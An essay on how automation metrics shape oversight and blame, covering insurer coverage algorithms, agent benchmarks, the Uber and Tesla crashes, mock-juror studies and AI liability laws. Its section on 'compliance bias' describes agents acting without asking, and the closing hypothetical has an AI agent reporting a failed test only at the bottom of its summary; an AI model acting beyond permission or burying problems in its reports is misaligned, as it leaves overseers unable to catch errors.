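That argument leaves out the coordinators' power to approve stays. A coordinator who can extend a stay but has a target to meet has a reason to refer the patient to a medical director instead. The prediction can then affect which patients risk a denial, even if no medical director sees it. UnitedHealth Group also states that coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule reviews of whether a stay should continue, although they decide the final schedule. So the algorithm can influence when someone considers ending coverage, even if a physician makes the decision.

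This matters less if the physicians review the cases carefully, since a careful physician would approve a longer stay for any patient who qualified. In 2021 naviHealth employees complained that one physician kept overturning their recommendations for continued care. According to Ross and Herman, a supervisor replied that this physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told the reporters that naviHealth trains its physicians to read all the documents in a case.

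In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March, a magistrate judge called documents about the coordinators "directly relevant" and told the insurer to hand over records of how it evaluated and paid them. The judge left open whether nH Predict had made coverage decisions. The case had not reached trial by 1 September, when the judge gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026).

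The target's existence is well documented, but its effect on patients is still disputed. The March order cites a Senate investigation that found the insurer's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This increase doesn't show the effect of the target alone, because the insurer had also handed the reviews to a different company, and the documented targets date from later years.

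The target also makes the metric an unreliable test of the algorithm. If employees are trying to make actual stays match the predictions, the two could be within 1% of each other even with a poor algorithm. Without the target, a match that close would be evidence that the predictions were good, at least on average.

### Agents that stop to ask

Metrics may also discourage AI agents from involving people. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that developers usually judge agents by how many tasks they complete and how few steps they take. An agent that stops to ask a question scores worse on both, even if the question was necessary. They call the resulting incentive to continue without asking "compliance bias".

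In one of their examples, a user tells a payroll agent to "give Sarah a bonus" without specifying which Sarah or how much. Suppose the agent knows the amount but not which of two Sarahs the user meant, and a test awards 1 point for paying the right Sarah and 0 for anything else. An agent that picks one at random scores 0.5 on average. An agent that asks scores 0 if the test has no user to answer.

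The scoring could discourage guessing by subtracting L points for paying the wrong person. An agent that guesses correctly with probability q would then score q − (1 − q)L on average, so guessing would beat asking only if q were greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 9 points, the agent would have to be more than 90% sure. Many tests have no such penalty. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite other researchers' observation that current tests of web-browsing agents give zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

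They show convincingly that common benchmarks have this flaw. They also claim that product metrics with the same flaw shape companies' deployment decisions, which is plausible, but they don't measure this effect. Claude Code is a partial counterexample. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and its February study found that on complex tasks Claude Code stopped for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not have stopped at the right moments.

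More questions from an agent aren't always better, judging by the 97% approval rate. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian built safeguards that make an agent pause when it lacks information or permission, and tested them in 144 scenarios. The safeguards blocked 87.5 to 91% of hazardous actions, but scored only 75 to 92% for usability on tasks the agent had permission to do. A company that measured only completed tasks would see how these pauses hinder work but miss the hazardous actions they prevent.

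### Can a human check make a bad system acceptable?

Governments often require a person to review an algorithm's decisions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies and related documents on such review. The first of its two criticisms is that most research suggests people can't do the job these policies give them. They tend to defer to automated advice, and when they do override it, they often make the result worse. In several parts of the United States, for example, judges frequently overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, which led to more detention.

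The second criticism is that a human check can make a flawed system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a program's predictions of reoffending when sentencing, as long as they kept their own discretion. The court worried about errors and bias in the predictions, and Green argues that it should have examined whether the program was good enough to use at all. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm for assessing job seekers, then called it only a "second opinion" when critics objected.

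In these cases, institutions cited human review to defend using an algorithm, but the cases don't show that the institutions would have rejected the algorithms without it. The evidence on people's ability to catch algorithms' errors also isn't all negative. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff had overridden many of its errors.

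Rates of agreement have also entered official guidance. Green describes European and British data-protection guidance that warns reviewers against agreeing with an algorithm too often, because the decision should then count as solely automated. This documents an effect on policy, but not necessarily on what reviewers do. A reviewer who rejects 5% of recommendations at random might pass this test, while a careful reviewer of a very accurate system might fail it. Green argues that officials who trust an algorithm only when people override it often should improve it or stop using it.

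Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the algorithm's use in writing, provide evidence that any planned human oversight works, and get approval through a public process. Green does not want governments to simply remove the human reviewer. Anthropic gathered evidence about human review before it changed Claude Code's default, and most of the policies in Green's survey are based on less. But Anthropic assessed that evidence itself and published it a week before the change took effect.

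## Do people blame whoever the metric treats as the exception?

Someone whose job is to check an AI system can be blamed for its mistakes, even if few people in that job would have caught them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this position after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the moral and legal responsibility despite having had little control over what happened, and that this protects the technology's reputation.

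One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measured airspeed. The autopilot could not work without those measurements, so the pilots had to fly the plane without the computer's usual protection against a stall (a loss of lift). One of them pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Two pilots were also moving their controls in opposite directions, and neither could feel the other's movements.

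French investigators listed poor system feedback and insufficient training alongside the crew's mistakes, but American news outlets focused on the pilots. CNN didn't mention until the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes.

The certification rule that Elish describes works much like a metric that treats the system as the default actor. An autopilot counts as functioning correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the autopilot still counts as having functioned correctly, so under the rule only the pilot can have failed.

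Elish picked these cases to illustrate the idea, so they can't show how common the pattern is. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses after technicians typed commands quickly. The press blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't see the fault, and the story became public only after months of inquiries had found the manufacturer responsible. Elish expects people to blame operators more when an accident is sudden and highly publicised.

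### A death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car, which had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. This timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

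| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision but holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
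| 0.02 | Disengages because the driver has steered | Turns the wheel |

Uber had not designed the software to expect people to cross outside crosswalks. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it also discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it never predicted her path correctly. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause hard braking, and it relied on the safety driver to handle real emergencies. It had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. When Volvo simulated the crash with that braking switched on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.

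Vasquez had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB found that her phone was streaming a television show and that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash. Her lawyers said she was looking at work messages on a different phone.

The NTSB also criticised Uber. About five months before the crash, the company had reduced its test crews from two people to one. It had cameras facing its drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Under its own rules, the NTSB does not assign fault or blame. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors.

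A disengagement rate would have given no warning. Vasquez looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes, but the first 22 glances had no consequences, so that stretch would have counted as trouble-free driving by the system. Her final turn of the wheel disengaged the system just before impact, and a rule based only on who was in control at impact would have classified the crash as human driving.

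Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. The case against Uber went to neighbouring Yavapai County because Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber on a safety campaign. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (WAMC, 2019). The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that the office did not explain its decision. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 (Houck, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*).

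She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023) reports her lawyer's argument at the hearing that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she "had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

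The Tempe crash only partly fits Elish's idea. Vasquez could have prevented it, and whichever phone she was looking at, she wasn't watching the road. But the NTSB named a driver, a company, a pedestrian and a state agency, and prosecutors charged only the driver. The prosecutor's argument at the hearing was about Vasquez's role responsibility, and these accounts show no sign that a disengagement rate or any other metric affected the decision to charge her.

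### Two drivers, one pedestrian

Awad, Levine and their colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with invented crashes to find out whether people generally blame the human more. In the first experiment, 786 Americans recruited online read about a car with a main driver and a second driver, whose job was to monitor the main driver and correct mistakes. Each driver could be a human or a machine.

Each participant read two scenarios. In one, the main driver was on a safe course, but the second driver intervened and steered into a pedestrian. In the other, the main driver was heading for a pedestrian and neither driver swerved. Participants rated each driver from 0 to 100 for blame and for causing the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

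*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, a preprint by Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), reports average blame scores between 81 and 87 for the second driver, whether human or machine, when only that driver made a mistake. The pattern changed when both drivers made mistakes.

| Main driver | Second driver | Main driver's score | Second driver's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 73.5 | 74.0 |
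| Human | Machine | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| Machine | Human | 57.2 | 72.7 |
| Machine | Machine | 67.5 | 68.5 |

A disengagement rate treats the second driver as the exception. If people blamed whoever had that role, the right-hand score would be clearly higher in every row. With two humans or two machines, the scores are almost the same. In the mixed pairs, the human scores higher in either role, by 24 points as the main driver and 16 as the second driver. Participants seem to have assigned blame based on who was human rather than who was supposed to intervene.

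The human's presence mainly reduced the blame placed on the machine. A machine driver scored about 10 points lower for blame with a human monitor than with a machine monitor, although it had made the same mistake. In the second experiment, a person sitting in a fully automated car still scored 33, despite having no part in the driving.

The gap between human and machine varied a lot. It was about 17 points in the first two experiments and 10.7 in the fourth, where 375 people read mock newspaper articles. In the fifth, where a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans read similar articles, the gap was 2.6 points, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance. In the third, the car hit either one person or five. The published paper reports a gap of 3.6 points for that experiment, but the preprint, which analysed more participants, reported no significant difference.

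Awad and Levine conclude that juries would tend to absolve carmakers when both the human and the machine had made mistakes, and that federal safety rules may therefore be necessary. The first two experiments support the prediction about juries better than the fifth, whose participants were probably the most like a real jury pool. Participants in the fifth experiment did not absolve the machine, giving it an average blame score of about 66. Real jurors would also hear evidence about what each side did wrong, such as details about Vasquez's phone.

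### When a radiologist disagrees with the AI

A medical experiment comes closer to testing a metric, because some participants saw the AI's error rate. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in a malpractice case about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the case, which differed in whether an AI had also read the scan, whether it had found the abnormality, and whether the participant learned how often the AI was wrong.

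Participants judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had caught what the radiologist missed. In that version, 72.9% found against the radiologist, according to AZmed, a company that sells radiology software. Bernstein warns that missing something the AI correctly found could be legally worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

This result fits the idea that people blame the exception, but it could also have another explanation. An override rate treats the AI's recommendation as the norm, and the radiologist who departed from it received more blame. However, the AI's correct answer was also evidence that the abnormality was visible on the scan. A juror might have reacted the same way if a second human radiologist had spotted it.

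Telling participants the AI's error rate softened these judgements, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*. This is sensible. If an AI flags 40 of 1,000 scans and only 10 of those show a real bleed, a radiologist who dismisses a flag will usually be right. A juror who hears only about the one missed bleed cannot know this.

So a reported metric can change how much people blame the human, at least in a hypothetical case. The experiment doesn't show that framing alone can have this effect, because participants who saw the error rate had information that the others lacked. But a manager who changes "the system handled 97%" to "people stepped in 3% of the time" adds no information.

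The same team later found that jurors also respond to how the radiologist worked. Its 2026 study used the same hypothetical case as its earlier work, according to Penn State. Nearly 75% of mock jurors thought a radiologist who reviewed the scan once had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% for a radiologist who reviewed it twice, even though the missed abnormality and the harm to the patient were the same.

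Jurors may reasonably have treated the second look as a sign of diligence. However, a hospital could respond by recording two reviews of every scan, even if the second took three seconds, which would protect radiologists without helping patients. AJMC (2026) adds that the results may not predict real verdicts, and that nobody yet knows whether a second review would reduce liability when the AI also misses the abnormality.

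### The person at the controls and the person watching

Jurors and managers judge as observers, which may affect whom they blame. Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, tested this with pairs of participants. One made decisions with help from an automated system while the other only watched. The researchers used two systems of different quality and compared how responsible each participant thought the decision-maker was.

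The pairs gave similar assessments of how capable the person and the system were and of how much the person had contributed overall, but they differed over bad outcomes. The people doing the task tended to blame the system's characteristics more than their own limitations, while the observers made too little allowance for how capable the system was.

The observers' mistake matters most when the system is much better than the person. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time and an operator working alone is right 75% of the time. Over 1,000 decisions, an operator who always follows the system makes 50 mistakes, and one who ignores it makes 250. If the operator can't reliably tell when the system is wrong, following it is the better policy. A manager who sees one of the 50 mistakes may still ask why the operator didn't stop it.

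Douer and Meyer conclude that managers may hold people responsible for bad outcomes even when those people were right to trust the system. They suggest showing both users and observers performance figures, along with an estimate of the human's share of responsibility from their entropy-based formula. That could help, and the mock-juror results for error rates also suggest this. But Douer and Meyer's experiment, which compared two roles and two systems, didn't test whether showing people such figures makes a difference.

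### How to test the framing itself

Awad and Levine's team varied who was driving, Bernstein's team varied what the AI had found or what jurors knew about it, and Douer and Meyer varied who was judging. None of these experiments gave people the same facts under different metrics, so they show that blame can shift, but not that a metric's choice of default actor shifts it.

A fairly simple experiment could test this directly. Every participant would read the same description of a test car and the safety driver's duties. They would learn that the car had reached 1,000 junctions and the driver had taken over at 30. At the next junction, the software fails to brake, the driver reacts late, and the car hits a cyclist. Only the summary of the car's record would differ between participants.

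| Summary shown | Subject of the sentence | Default actor |
|---|---|---|
| "The system drove through 970 of 1,000 junctions without a takeover" | The system | The system |
| "The safety driver took over at 30 of 1,000 junctions" | The person | The system |
| "The safety driver kept the system on at 970 of 1,000 junctions" | The person | The person |
| No summary | – | – |

Comparing only the first two summaries would test just a change of grammatical subject, because both treat the system's driving as normal and the takeover as the exception. The third is necessary because it presents leaving the system on as the driver's own decision. "The system handled 97%" would be a poor choice for the first summary, since "handled" suggests that the system did well.

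Participants should rate the driver, the software and the company separately, because people who blame the driver less might blame either of the others more. Some should read a version in which only the driver or only the software made a mistake. Awad and Levine's results suggest that a clear mistake by one party would outweigh any effect of the summary.

The experiment would have to be large to detect a small effect. If ratings on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 30, researchers would need about 140 people per summary for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point shift in blame. Detecting a shift of 2.6 points, the gap between human and machine in the representative sample, would take about 2,100 people per summary.

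## Who is held liable, and do the metrics count as evidence?

Real jurors do more than rate blame. A judge tells them what the claimant has to prove, usually that the defendant broke a duty of care or supplied a defective product, and that this helped cause the harm. What the law expects of the defendant depends partly on how much control they had. None of this is measured as a rate, so a company does not owe 97% of the damages just because its software makes 97% of the decisions.

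A rate can still be evidence. If a car maker counts how often drivers ignore its warnings, it can't easily claim it didn't know. If it advertises a crash rate, it has influenced what buyers expect. A record of near misses may also show that the company could have prevented an accident.

### A dropped phone in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on along a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and driving at 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

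*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, records facts that look bad for McGee. He told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking, and he accepted that reacting to a stop sign was his job, not the car's. Both sides agreed that in the five seconds before the crash, he was better placed than Tesla to avoid it. Autopilot is only a Level 2 system, so he was still the driver.

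Tesla argued that McGee was therefore the only legal cause. Judge Beth Bloom disagreed and sent the case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, to a jury. Under Florida law an injury can have several legal causes, and a defendant can be liable without being the main one. The plaintiffs' experts said that Autopilot made drivers complacent, and that Tesla let them use it on roads it wasn't designed for and monitored their attention poorly. Bloom found enough evidence for a jury to decide whether these were defects that contributed substantially to the crash.

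In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). Porter and colleagues' causal test would identify both as causes without ranking them, but Florida's damages rules required a percentage. Michigan Public's *A jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* (2025) puts the compensation at $129 million, so Tesla's share came to about $42.6 million. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs had sued McGee separately and settled. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

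This jury assigned the human the larger share of the blame but also blamed the carmaker, contrary to Awad and Levine's prediction about juries. This is only one verdict, and the jurors heard far more about Tesla than Awad and Levine's participants learned about the hypothetical cars in their study.

### What the car had counted

A particularly damaging number in the car's own records was the 23 times Autopilot had locked McGee out for inattentive driving in the three months he owned the car, often less than ten minutes apart. Tesla calls each lockout a "strikeout". McGee frequently got around them by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. On his last trip, he already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

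A strikeout count records only the driver's lapses, so taken alone it supports Tesla's view that McGee was reckless. The plaintiffs used the same 23 events to argue that Tesla had recorded his misuse and done little to stop it. One of their experts said that Tesla could have disabled automated steering for a week after three forced disengagements. Tesla was already logging these events but imposed no such consequence on the driver.

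Both readings are sound and consistent with the jury's split. Causation is the harder problem, because the plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even in a car without Autopilot. Bloom replied that the plaintiffs did not have to rule this out with certainty for the case to go to a jury.

The crash data also contained evidence for both sides. It showed that the car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but had neither sounded an alarm nor applied the emergency brakes. It also showed that about 66 seconds before the crash, the car had displayed an alert that cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it. Autopilot disengaged about 1.65 seconds before impact, so a count based on who was in control at impact would have classified the crash as happening under human control.

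For years the plaintiffs didn't have all of this data. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) reports that Tesla denied having the missing data until a hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered it from a chip in the car. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) stressed that the court had found no bad faith and no harm to the plaintiffs' case, and complained that the plaintiffs' lawyers had still told the jury there had been a cover-up.

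### Did the safety claims count?

Before the crash, Tesla had published a Vehicle Safety Report that purported to show that cars using Autopilot were far safer than cars without it. The plaintiffs said the report "in no way represented the true rates of accidents". They also sued for negligent misrepresentation, but Bloom dismissed that claim because in Florida the injured person must have relied on the false statement. Benavides Leon and Angulo were standing beside a road, and nobody suggested they had relied on Tesla's claims about Autopilot.

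A bystander may have no claim based on a misleading safety statistic alone, but the statistic can still be evidence in a claim about a defective product. One Florida test for a defect is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, and advertising helps form that expectation. The other is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

The same evidence could be admissible on one question and not on another. The table follows Tesla's account of the trial, which is one side's version.

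| Evidence | What the jury could use it for | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier crashes involving Autopilot | Whether Tesla knew about them | That a defect had caused them |
| Elon Musk's general statements about Autopilot | What an ordinary consumer would expect | That Tesla deserved punitive damages, since McGee had not heard the statements |
| Tesla's handling of the crash data | Whether Tesla was liable | That Tesla deserved punitive damages |

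The judge's limit on using the earlier crashes as evidence would suit most counts of incidents. A list of 20 crashes can show that a company had reason to investigate, even if nobody has worked out what caused them. The system-failure reports that California now collects could be used similarly in a future trial. However, jurors may not keep to such a limit. Tesla argued that the earlier crashes had inflamed the jury despite the judge's instruction. The jurors gave no reasons, so nobody can tell how much any of this evidence affected the award.

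### A dispute about a denominator

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict. She refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit.

Business groups supported Tesla in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed on 9 July. They argue that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that Tesla might have faced less liability if it had offered no driver assistance. They also say companies will add fewer safety features if courts punish them for adding one without several others.

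That concern is reasonable, but it assumes that Autopilot only made McGee's driving safer. The plaintiffs argued that it had also made him less attentive. They pointed out that General Motors was already restricting its own system to suitable roads. This weakens the claim that nobody in the industry did so, but it doesn't prove that such a restriction would have stopped McGee from speeding or reaching for his phone.

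The appeal also depends partly on how much of the compensation counts when applying Florida's cap on punitive damages, which is generally three times the compensation. Bloom compared the $200 million in punitive damages with the full $129 million in compensation, a ratio of about 1.6. The Chamber compares it with only Tesla's 33% share of the compensation, a ratio of 4.7, which would put the award over the cap.

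| How the appeal court might treat the punitive damages | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them as they are | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Limit them to three times Tesla's share | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Limit them to Tesla's share, as Tesla says the US Constitution requires | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| Remove them | $0 | $42.6 million |

With the smaller denominator, McGee's 67% share of responsibility reduces both the compensation Tesla pays and the maximum punitive damages it could owe. The Chamber points out that with the larger denominator, a company only 1% responsible for a $1 million loss could owe $3 million in punitive damages on top of $10,000 in compensation. But the victims' harm was the same whatever McGee's share, and punitive damages are about how badly Tesla behaved.

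Tesla's best argument for removing the punitive damages altogether is probably *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court refused to allow them over another Autopilot crash. The court described Autopilot as state-of-the-art. Judge Bloom found that case different because the plaintiffs in hers had more evidence of what Tesla knew and could have fixed.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), still listed the appeal as pending in August. The verdict shows that a jury will hold a company partly liable for a crash that the driver could have prevented by paying attention, but the judgment could still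 be overturned.

### Laws that name the actor

It took six years and a trial to decide how much of one crash was Tesla's responsibility. Legislators can settle part of the question in advance by specifying in law who is responsible for what the system does.

When police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, there was no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, under Assembly Bill 1777, an officer who sees a car break a traffic law in autonomous mode can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer. The notice carries no automatic fine, but the DMV can use it when reviewing the company's permit.

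These notices will probably become a metric too. Notices per million miles would imply that the system is the default actor and the company is answerable for it, which is sensible. But a notice is one officer's allegation, and a company will receive fewer notices if its cars drive mostly where there are few police. A software error and bad advice from a remote assistant would also be counted the same way.

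Another California law, Assembly Bill 316, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers AI in general. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. An employer therefore can't escape a claim by showing that its AI agent deleted a customer's files without anyone telling it to.

AB 316 doesn't make the employer automatically liable. The claimant still has to prove the case, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of other people or companies. A defendant can't use the agent's having acted on its own as a defence, but may have one if the customer switched off backups the defendant had told them to keep. A company can also use a high autonomous-completion rate to argue that its system is reliable.

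Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat is the "user-in-charge" while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, and is not criminally liable for how the car drives during that time. If the car speeds, regulators deal with the company behind the system. The user-in-charge remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance and making sure children wear seat belts.

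Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". That definition would exclude every supervised test mile that California counts as autonomous. It would not have helped McGee, because Autopilot is a Level 2 system.

The protection ends when the car asks the person to take over and a set transition period runs out. After that, the person is liable as an ordinary driver. This resembles the certification rule for autopilots that Elish described. The fairness of the British rule will depend on whether the period is long enough for someone who has not been watching the road, as the law allows.

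Compensation works differently. Under an earlier British law, from 2018, the insurer generally pays the victim of a crash caused by a car that was driving itself, then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. A victim like Angulo would not have to wait for a jury to divide responsibility.

The user-in-charge rules are not yet in use. The government plans to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. The Act also restricts marketing that could make people think a car can drive itself when it is not authorised to, which would put names like "Autopilot" at some risk.

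### When does following a score become an automated decision?

European data-protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. A company might try to avoid this rule by having an employee click "approve" or "refuse". In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union looked beyond the human's formal role in case C-634/21, which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA.

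A woman whose loan application had failed asked the credit agency SCHUFA for information about her data. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but withheld the weightings as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's reading, the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency would have no duty to.

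The court set no percentage for "draws strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. This suggests measuring how often people with poor scores are refused, rather than how often the lender and the score agree overall. Suppose two banks each receive 1,000 applications, 100 of them with poor scores.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Poor scores refused, out of 100 | 50 | 97 |
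| Good scores accepted, out of 900 | 900 | 500 |
| Decisions that agree with the score | 95% | 59.7% |

Bank A agrees with the score 95% of the time but lends to half the people with poor scores. Bank B agrees much less often, because it rejects many people with good scores for other reasons, such as low income, but it almost always refuses people with poor scores. An applicant with a poor score therefore has a better argument against the score Bank B uses, even though Bank A has the higher overall agreement rate.

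Even 97% isn't conclusive, since Bank B's staff might have refused the same 97 people for their obvious other debts without seeing the score. To test this, the bank could have some staff decide before they see the score and count how many change their minds afterwards. A regulator could also compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off. If the acceptance rate drops from 80% to 5% between people who are otherwise almost identical, the score very likely caused the drop.

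### What must a human overseer be able to do?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses the same problem through design. Developers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants, must build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to defer to it, and override or stop it. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

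These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The Act doesn't set a minimum override rate, and such a rate would be easy to game. But without a measure of how many errors reviewers catch, a regulator might check only that the system has a stop button and a trained person overseeing it.

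The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with harm that has already happened. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless.

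The directive also helps claimants obtain logs. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to rebut this. A company in Tesla's position would therefore have a strong reason to search its servers thoroughly when first asked for data.

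Percentages of fault matter less to the victim under these rules, because a third party's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes when a defect also contributed to the harm. If a European court found that a defect in a car had contributed to a crash like McGee's, the bystanders could claim all their compensation from the manufacturer, which could then seek a contribution from the driver under national law. The directive provides no punitive damages, so the total would probably be far smaller than in Florida.

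### One bad change and one log

Suppose a software company in California runs a payment service for online shops, and an AI agent from another firm writes much of its code. The agent writes a 300-line change that contains a bug. An engineer approves the change, payments fail for six hours, and a shop loses $400,000 in sales.

The shop sues and obtains logs showing that the engineer's team approves 97% of the agent's changes and that this engineer spent 40 seconds on the faulty one. The company expects each engineer to review 120 changes in an eight-hour day, or one every four minutes without a break. The agent had reported one failed test at the bottom of its summary.

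| Party | How it would use the logs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | The company approved nearly everything, and its quota made careful review impossible | Good code would also produce a 97% approval rate |
| The engineer | The whole team worked this way because the company required it | The summary reported a failed test |
| The employer | A qualified person reviewed the change, and the team did reject 3% of changes | The company set the quota and chose the agent |
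| The toolmaker | Its agent reported the problem, and the customer decided to go live | It may have known that customers seldom read the summaries |

All four could quote the 97%, but the 40-second review time is much better evidence of how carefully the engineer reviewed this change. Suppose careful engineers spend under a minute on 5% of changes this long, and careless ones do so on 80%. A judge who initially thought a careful review and a careless one equally likely should now put the chance of a careless one at about 94% (0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.05)).

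The shop would also have to show that a proper review would probably have prevented the loss. This is easy if careful engineers catch this kind of bug 90% of the time. If the rate is only 30%, the engineer's haste may not have mattered, and the shop would do better to argue that the company should never have relied on human review alone. The failed test makes the shop's case easier, because the engineer only had to read the summary to see it. A company could measure the catch rate by planting errors and counting how many its reviewers find, but few will have done so.

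If the shop sues, it will most likely sue the employer. Employers are normally liable for mistakes their staff make at work, and California generally requires them to cover losses that employees incur in doing their jobs, so the engineer has more to fear from discipline at work than from a lawsuit. In either case, the quota would be a better defence than the team's approval rate, because it shows who decided how much attention each change would get.

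AB 316 would stop both the employer and the toolmaker from arguing that the agent had caused the outage autonomously, but each could still blame the other. The employer might point out that the toolmaker advertises how much work its agent completes "without human changes", yet relies on human review when something goes wrong. The advertisement could make the employer's trust in the agent look more reasonable, though it doesn't prove a defect.

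Much of the outcome would depend on contracts. The payment company's terms probably limit what it owes the shop, and the toolmaker's terms probably tell customers to check all output. Where no contract applies, American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. They also have not settled when software counts as a product in liability law, or what a reasonably careful review of AI-written code involves. If most companies approve such code in under a minute, a court could accept that as normal practice or decide that the whole industry is careless.

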